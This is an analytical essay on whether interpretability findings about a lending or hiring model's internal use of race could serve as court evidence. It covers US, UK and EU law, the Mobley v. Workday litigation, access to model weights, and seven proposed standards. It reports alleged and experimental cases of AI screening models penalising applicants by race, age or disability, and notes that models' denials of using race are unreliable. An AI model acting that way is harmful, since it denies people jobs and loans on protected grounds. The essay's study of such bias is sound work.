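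Researchers could measure both kinds of error by training three groups of lending models. One group would penalise applicants whose names or postcodes suggested that they were Black, another would penalise only signs of poverty, and the third would do neither. Several teams would then examine the models without knowing which was which. The models that penalise poverty would be the most informative, because erasure and patching can easily make a penalty for poverty look like the use of race. The error rates would also matter to a court deciding whether to admit evidence from such analyses.

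## What standard an internal finding would have to meet in law

An internal finding helps in court only if it bears on something one side has to prove and the judge considers the method reliable enough to admit. A claimant in a US disparate impact case may not need one, because the case doesn't depend on what the model computed. A disparate treatment case depends on why the applicant was rejected, which the model's activations might help to show. Since 2025, federal policy has pushed US claimants towards disparate treatment claims.

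### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on April 23, 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. It told agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws and regulations that impose it. In September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates complaints about employers, told its staff to close most pending charges that rested on disparate impact alone. In December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact liability from its lending rule in 2026.

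None of this repealed a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised it in housing law in 2015. An executive order can't change either law, so job applicants can still bring these claims themselves, but they have mostly lost the help of federal agencies, which can demand records that an individual would struggle to get. Loan applicants are worse off because the credit regulation no longer recognises disparate impact, though the lawsuit filed in October could reverse that.

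Some states have moved the other way. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, and from using zip codes "as a proxy for protected classes". A claimant could prove the first violation from outcomes, but proving the second could require evidence of what the software does with a zip code, depending on which meaning of "proxy" the courts adopt. New Jersey adopted rules in December 2025 that confirm disparate impact liability under state law, including for automated tools.

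*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 1, 2026, stops employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. Under such a rule, an employer can't excuse discrimination by saying that software made the decision. An employer who offers evidence that the software ignored race is making a different defence, which is that no discrimination took place.

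### Where *Mobley v. Workday* stands

Derek Mobley's case against Workday is the most prominent US test of these rules. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Judge Rita Lin allowed him to sue the software company as an agent of the employers that use its screening tools. She had asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers. The lawyer accepted that the employers would be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew. Lin concluded that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that situation unless the law reached vendors.

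Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he hadn't plausibly alleged that Workday intended its tools to discriminate (Law and the Workplace, 2024). She let the disparate impact claims continue. One of Mobley's many rejections had come less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., and he alleged that Workday trained its systems on biased data. Lin thought this made it plausible that the software was rejecting him for something other than his qualifications.

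In June 2026, she also allowed claims under California law to proceed. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, describes one from a plaintiff with asthma who has survived cancer. The plaintiff alleges that hiring tools can infer a disability from employment gaps or a history of medical leave. Workday argued only that the plaintiff had no permission to add the claim, so the court hasn't considered whether the software makes this inference.

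The plaintiffs asked on September 14 to proceed as a class. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports their argument that Mobley's degree from Morehouse College could have indicated his race. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked the judge to break up a separate group of more than 15,000 people with age claims. The judge had let that group form in May 2025 under a lenient standard, but courts examine the evidence more closely at this later stage (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The hearing on both requests is set for March 9, 2027.

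According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation. The three features in dispute came from two companies that trained them on different data, and each employer decides whether to switch them on. An internal finding about one feature would therefore prove little about the others.

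Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that hadn't. This comparison is weak because most applicants would report rejection or silence from both groups of employers even if the features had kept some of them from getting a job. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, put the 2024 total at more than 356 million applications and 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications.

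So far, the parties have argued over who made the decisions and whom the software scored. A finding about what the models compute would matter only after the plaintiffs had settled those points. The court also couldn't assume that a signal of race counts against an applicant, because open models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse in Karvonen and Marks's experiments.

### The initial showing

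Suppose Lakisha Washington brings a claim of disparate treatment. If she has no direct evidence of discrimination, US courts usually follow three steps from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). She first has to show that she belongs to a protected group, that she was qualified, that the employer rejected her, and that it kept considering people with similar qualifications. Many courts have adapted these steps to lending.

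A plaintiff suing a bank doesn't need an internal finding for her complaint, and she is unlikely to have one before the lawsuit begins. The complaint only has to make discrimination plausible. If the bank uses a model whose weights are public, a published study of that model could help show this, especially if the study used similar applications and a similar prompt.

The bank must then give a lawful reason for refusing the applicant. It only has to produce some evidence of that reason, and she still has to prove discrimination. US lenders already have to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the rejection, such as too much debt.

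The bank might add that its model doesn't use race. Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools "are not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics". But language models can guess race from names without being trained to, so a statement about what the company meant to teach the software doesn't establish what it learned.

Asking the model whether it used race wouldn't settle the matter either. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, argues that a model's statement about itself is evidence only if it refers to that model and depends on the state it reports. Šekrst traced small models' denials of consciousness to the example dialogues used in later training, and concluded that trained denials are no better evidence than trained affirmations. The second condition applies equally to denials about race, so a bank that offers its model's denial as evidence would have to show that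 the model would have answered differently if it had used race.

### Pretext

Washington can next try to prove that the bank's reason is a pretext. An internal finding might help her here even if it doesn't concern race. If the bank cites her debts, an analyst could test whether the part of the activation that tracks debt had any effect on her score. If it had none, the bank's reason was wrong. She might get the same result more easily by resubmitting her application with lower debts.

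In *Reeves v. Sanderson* (2000), the Supreme Court held that if a jury finds an employer's explanation false, it may infer discrimination but doesn't have to. But many courts don't treat an honest mistake as pretext. A loan officer who sincerely repeated the model's explanation would have a good defense, even if an analyst proved the explanation false.

### Causation and intent

Washington must also prove that race caused the decision, meaning that she would have got the loan if her race had been different and everything else the same. The Supreme Court applied this but-for test in 2020 to section 1981, a law from 1866 that bans race discrimination in contracts, including jobs and loans. Under Title VII, job applicants need only show that race was a motivating factor to win, but they get no damages and no job if the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway.

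Suppose the bank's model approves scores above zero, and replacing the race signal in Washington's application with the one in Emily Walsh's raises Washington's score by 0.3. If she scored −0.1, the replacement raises her score to 0.2 and she gets the loan, so race was a but-for cause. If she scored −1.0, race still counted against her, but she is refused either way. In a job case, that might make race a motivating factor. An analyst who reported only whether decisions changed would miss the second case.

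A paired audit could also produce the −0.1 and the 0.2. The internal swap adds information only if it changes the inference about race without changing the name's other associations, such as class and age. Masked use of race fails the but-for test under either method, because changing an applicant's race everywhere in the computation does not change the score.

Even proof of but-for causation does not settle the question of intent. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor influences an unbiased manager's decision. A model that marks down Black applicants has much the same effect as the supervisor, but the ruling depended on the supervisor's intent to cause harm.

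Washington's lawyers might do better with *Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), in which a city made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Court treated this as sex discrimination, even though the city had no ill will toward women, because the rule itself sorted people by sex. The lawyers could argue that a model that infers race and deducts points for it contains such a rule. An internal finding would then be central evidence. The argument is a stretch, since people wrote down and adopted the pension rule knowing what it did, while the bank may have learned of its model's rule only from the lawsuit.

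That last point also gives the bank a reason to be careful about investigating, because continuing to use the model after finding a race penalty looks more deliberate.

### The shifting burden in Britain and the EU

British and EU claimants have an easier task because part of the burden of proof can move to the defendant. Under section 136 of Britain's Equality Act, a claimant must first prove facts from which a court could conclude, if there were no other explanation, that discrimination took place. The court must then find for the claimant unless the defendant proves that it did not discriminate. EU directives have a similar rule.

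A difference in race and a difference in treatment aren't enough to shift the burden of proof. The Court of Appeal required "something more" in *Madarassy v Nomura* (2007). Evidence that the bank's model gives different answers to the same application under different names would probably suffice. An internal finding could also suffice, but the claimant would rarely need one.

A defendant's secrecy can help the claimant. In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU's highest court considered a pay system so opaque that employees couldn't tell how the employer set their wages. Once women showed they earned less on average, the employer had to prove that the system didn't discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), the court held that a job applicant has no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that an employer's refusal to disclose anything can count towards shifting the burden of proof. A lender that won't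 let anyone test its model takes a similar risk.

Internal evidence could be more valuable to the defendant once the burden has shifted, because British courts then expect proof that race played no part at all in the decision. A bank could offer a paired audit along with an internal test that found no effect of race on the score. The internal test would help only if it could have detected a small effect. A finding that the model can infer race wouldn't defeat the defence, because UK law has no general ban on knowing or considering a protected characteristic (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025, *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*).

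The bank could also use internal evidence to argue that its model responded to something the law doesn't protect. Sargeant and Magnusson give the example of a lender that refuses applicants who own an Android phone instead of an iPhone. The policy penalises people for having less money, but poverty isn't a protected characteristic, so it isn't direct discrimination. If a swap showed that Washington's postcode lowered her score only through an inference about wealth, the bank might defeat her direct claim. She could still claim indirect discrimination. She wouldn't have to prove why the criterion disadvantages Black applicants, and the bank would have to justify using it.

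### What European law makes companies record and explain

The EU's AI Act treats most systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers must write technical documentation covering the system's general logic, main design choices, accuracy for particular groups and potentially discriminatory effects. The system must also log its operation automatically, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties for hiring and credit systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

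The documentation goes to regulators, and the Act doesn't require anyone to analyse activations. A rejected applicant has a narrower right under Article 86 to a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. "The model scored your application, mainly on income and debts" might satisfy Article 86 even if an inference about race had also lowered the score.

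Testing for racial bias requires data on race, which EU privacy law restricts. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data wouldn't do and they limited access to the data and deleted it afterwards. The 2026 amendments extended this permission to other AI systems and to companies that use AI systems, still only where strictly necessary. Sex and age aren't in the specially restricted category, so auditors can test for bias on those under the ordinary privacy rules. The permission makes it easier for a company to build a probe for race or check one against people's actual race, but it doesn't give claimants any access.

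Privacy law may give claimants more information. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The EU's highest court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides what she may see.

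### Who can get the weights and logs

Washington may need evidence from two companies. The bank has her application, the prompt and perhaps the logs, while the developer has the weights. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) points out that a developer that isn't a party to the lawsuit has stronger protection against demands for access. The developer may also have updated or withdrawn the model by the time she sues.

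A court will order a company to give a claimant access only if she shows that she needs it, but she often can't show this without information that only the company has. The best evidence of this problem comes from criminal cases involving TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA samples. Defendants asked for its source code in 24 proceedings, and courts refused in 21.

Two of those cases show what can affect whether a court grants access to a program's code. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California court thought that published descriptions of the method and studies of its accuracy were enough without it. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court granted access, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven studies and had been professionally involved in the seventh. The defence could also point to FST, a similar program whose owner had been ordered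 by another court to disclose its code. That code showed that FST ignored some weakly informative data in a way that could overstate the likelihood of guilt. Nobody could have learned this from a description of the method. Similarly, a claimant might use findings about a public model to argue for access to a private one, though the company would reply that its model is different.

Companies can also deny that the software mattered. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, Black homeowners allege that the insurer scrutinised their claims more heavily. State Farm replied that employees handled each claim individually, which, if true, would also make it harder for the homeowners to sue as a class. A bank could likewise argue that a loan officer made the final decision. Even with a perfect finding about the model, Washington would then still have to prove that the model influenced the officer.

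Cen and colleagues propose that courts treat different kinds of access as partly interchangeable. A developer that won't hand over its weights might instead allow supervised testing, or provide documentation and enough queries for systematic tests. Under their proposal, the legal claim would determine the baseline level of access. The exact prompt and unlimited queries could be enough for Washington to show that her name changed the decision. Separating an inference about race from one about class would require access to activations, though the developer could run an agreed analysis on its own machines and hand over the results.

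Supervised access has its own problems. In *The New York Times v. Microsoft*, OpenAI provided two virtual machines on which news publishers could search its training data. After the newspaper had spent more than 150 hours searching, the programs and search results on one machine were deleted, and each side blamed the other.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examined 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of 109 cases where they had some access to evidence, and in one of 11 where they had none. These figures greatly exaggerate the value of access. Stewart acknowledges that stronger cases are more likely to obtain evidence. Stewart also classified every case alone, and counted borderline cases as having partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims. Challengers with such claims would be more likely to win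 anyway.

Challengers with only partial access won 56 of 58 cases, so few can have needed a complete view of the system. One of Stewart's successful cases is the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 2023 settlement with iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software rejected older applicants. According to the commission, one applicant was rejected when she gave her real date of birth, then got an interview when she submitted the same application with a more recent date of birth. Stewart proposes giving everyone a right to run such tests on decisions about themselves, without seeing inside the model.

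### Getting the finding admitted

Judges in US federal courts decide whether a jury may hear an expert. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that calls the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested five questions about a method, none of them decisive alone: whether anyone has tested it, whether it has passed peer review, how often it is wrong, what standards control its use, and whether the relevant experts accept it.

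Activation patching and steering would do reasonably well on testing, because researchers have tried them on models whose workings they know. They would do badly on error rates, since nobody has measured how often they wrongly find race in a lending model. There are no agreed standards either, and a lawyer could cite Mahale's results, in which defensible choices led to incompatible findings. Acceptance depends on the claim, since most researchers would accept that an intervention changed an output but disagree about when a direction represents a concept.

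A judge can also admit only part of an expert's opinion. For example, a judge might admit testimony that replacing part of the activation raised an applicant's score by 0.3, since the other side can repeat that measurement, but exclude the conclusion that the model discriminated against her because she is Black, which requires several further steps. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide. An expert would invite that objection by pushing activations 40 times as far as a change of name does and then testifying about an ordinary application.

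A proposed Rule 707 would hold machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert to the same reliability requirements as expert testimony. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vela and Pellicer, 2026) says the relevant committee approved the rule on June 10, 2025, but the committee only approved publishing it for comment. The judiciary took comments until February 2026. Under its rulemaking timetable, the rule couldn't take effect before December 2027.

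The rule would change little for an analyst who testifies in person if courts adopted it, because Rule 702 already applies to that testimony. It could matter if a bank submitted a report by an AI agent that had investigated the lending model and found no bias. Without the rule, the bank might present the report as the output of a machine and avoid questions about the agent's error rate.

British employment tribunals aren't bound by strict rules of evidence, so they are more likely to hear a weak analysis and give it little weight than to exclude it.

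### Seven requirements

No court, statute or regulator has set a standard for internal findings about discrimination. The following list draws on the experiments and legal rules described so far to set out what an analyst should be able to show before testifying that a model used an applicant's race.

1. **Independent identification.** The analyst locates race in the activations using texts other than the disputed applications, and without using the decisions. A direction chosen because it changes loan decisions will change loan decisions, whatever it represents. It should also respond to more than one signal of race, such as names the analyst hasn't used before and colleges.

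2. **Natural size.** The intervention replaces the race signal with a value from a matching real application.

3. **A matched placebo.** Changes of the same size, at the same place, in directions unrelated to race have much less effect. Random directions are an easy placebo to beat. A harder one is the difference between two sets of names from the same racial group, scaled to the same length.

4. **Specificity.** The intervention changes the model's estimate of race and leaves its estimates of income, class, age and writing style alone. A method that can't tell a penalty for race from a penalty for poverty can't support a claim of direct discrimination.

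5. **Adequate power.** The analyst states the smallest effect that the test could reliably have detected. This matters most for a defendant, whose case rests on finding nothing.

6. **Replication.** Another analyst gets the same answer from a plan that both sides fixed in advance, preferably with a second method that has different weaknesses.

7. **The deployed version.** The analysis covers the weights, prompt, settings and surrounding software that produced the decision.

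Specificity, meaning that a test does not flag a model that applies the same rule to everyone, is easy to overlook. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a test that uses Shapley values, which divide a model's prediction among its inputs. A second model predicts each person's group from these values, and Ferrara takes success as proof that the first model treats the groups differently. But if a lending model uses only income and one group is poorer, income will contribute less to that group's scores. The second model will then predict group better than chance, even though the lender applied the same rule to everyone.

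Ferrara's work is more helpful on statistical power, because it calculates the smallest disparity that an audit can detect in a group of a given size. Smaller disparities fall in a "no-power zone", where the data can't settle whether they exist. For example, if a model approves about half of all applicants, an audit with 100 separate applications from each group will reliably detect only gaps of about 20 percentage points or more. Detecting a gap of 5 points takes about 1,560 applications per group. Paired applications need fewer, because they remove the differences between applicants. A defendant could strengthen a negative result by training a copy of its model to penalise Black applicants slightly and showing that the same test detects the penalty.

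Replicating a finding with a second method measurably strengthens it only if the two methods fail for different reasons. In the earlier example of a method that errs on 10% of models, only half of the models it flagged used race, which falls just short of the civil standard of proof. If a second method with the same error rates also flags a model, and the two methods' errors are unrelated, the probability that the model uses race rises to 90%. If both methods rely on the same faulty race direction, the probability may barely rise.

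Vela and Pellicer offer a partial solution for the deployed version, taken from computer forensics. They freeze a model after testing it and record its hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash later proves that the model in use is the one that was tested, but not that the testing was any good. Their own process had been certifying the wrong kind of classifier throughout development, and they noticed only when the classifier labelled all the legitimate traffic in a real recording as malicious. A bank that rents a language model over the internet may be unable to record a hash, because it never has the file.

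Karvonen and Marks's hiring study comes closer to these requirements than most, especially on independent identification. But it had no placebo, its edit probably wasn't fully specific, and it didn't use any employer's own prompts. Its results could support an expert's opinion that such models can favour candidates by race in realistic hiring prompts. To give an opinion about why a particular employer rejected a particular person, an expert would need a new analysis of that employer's system that included the rejected application.
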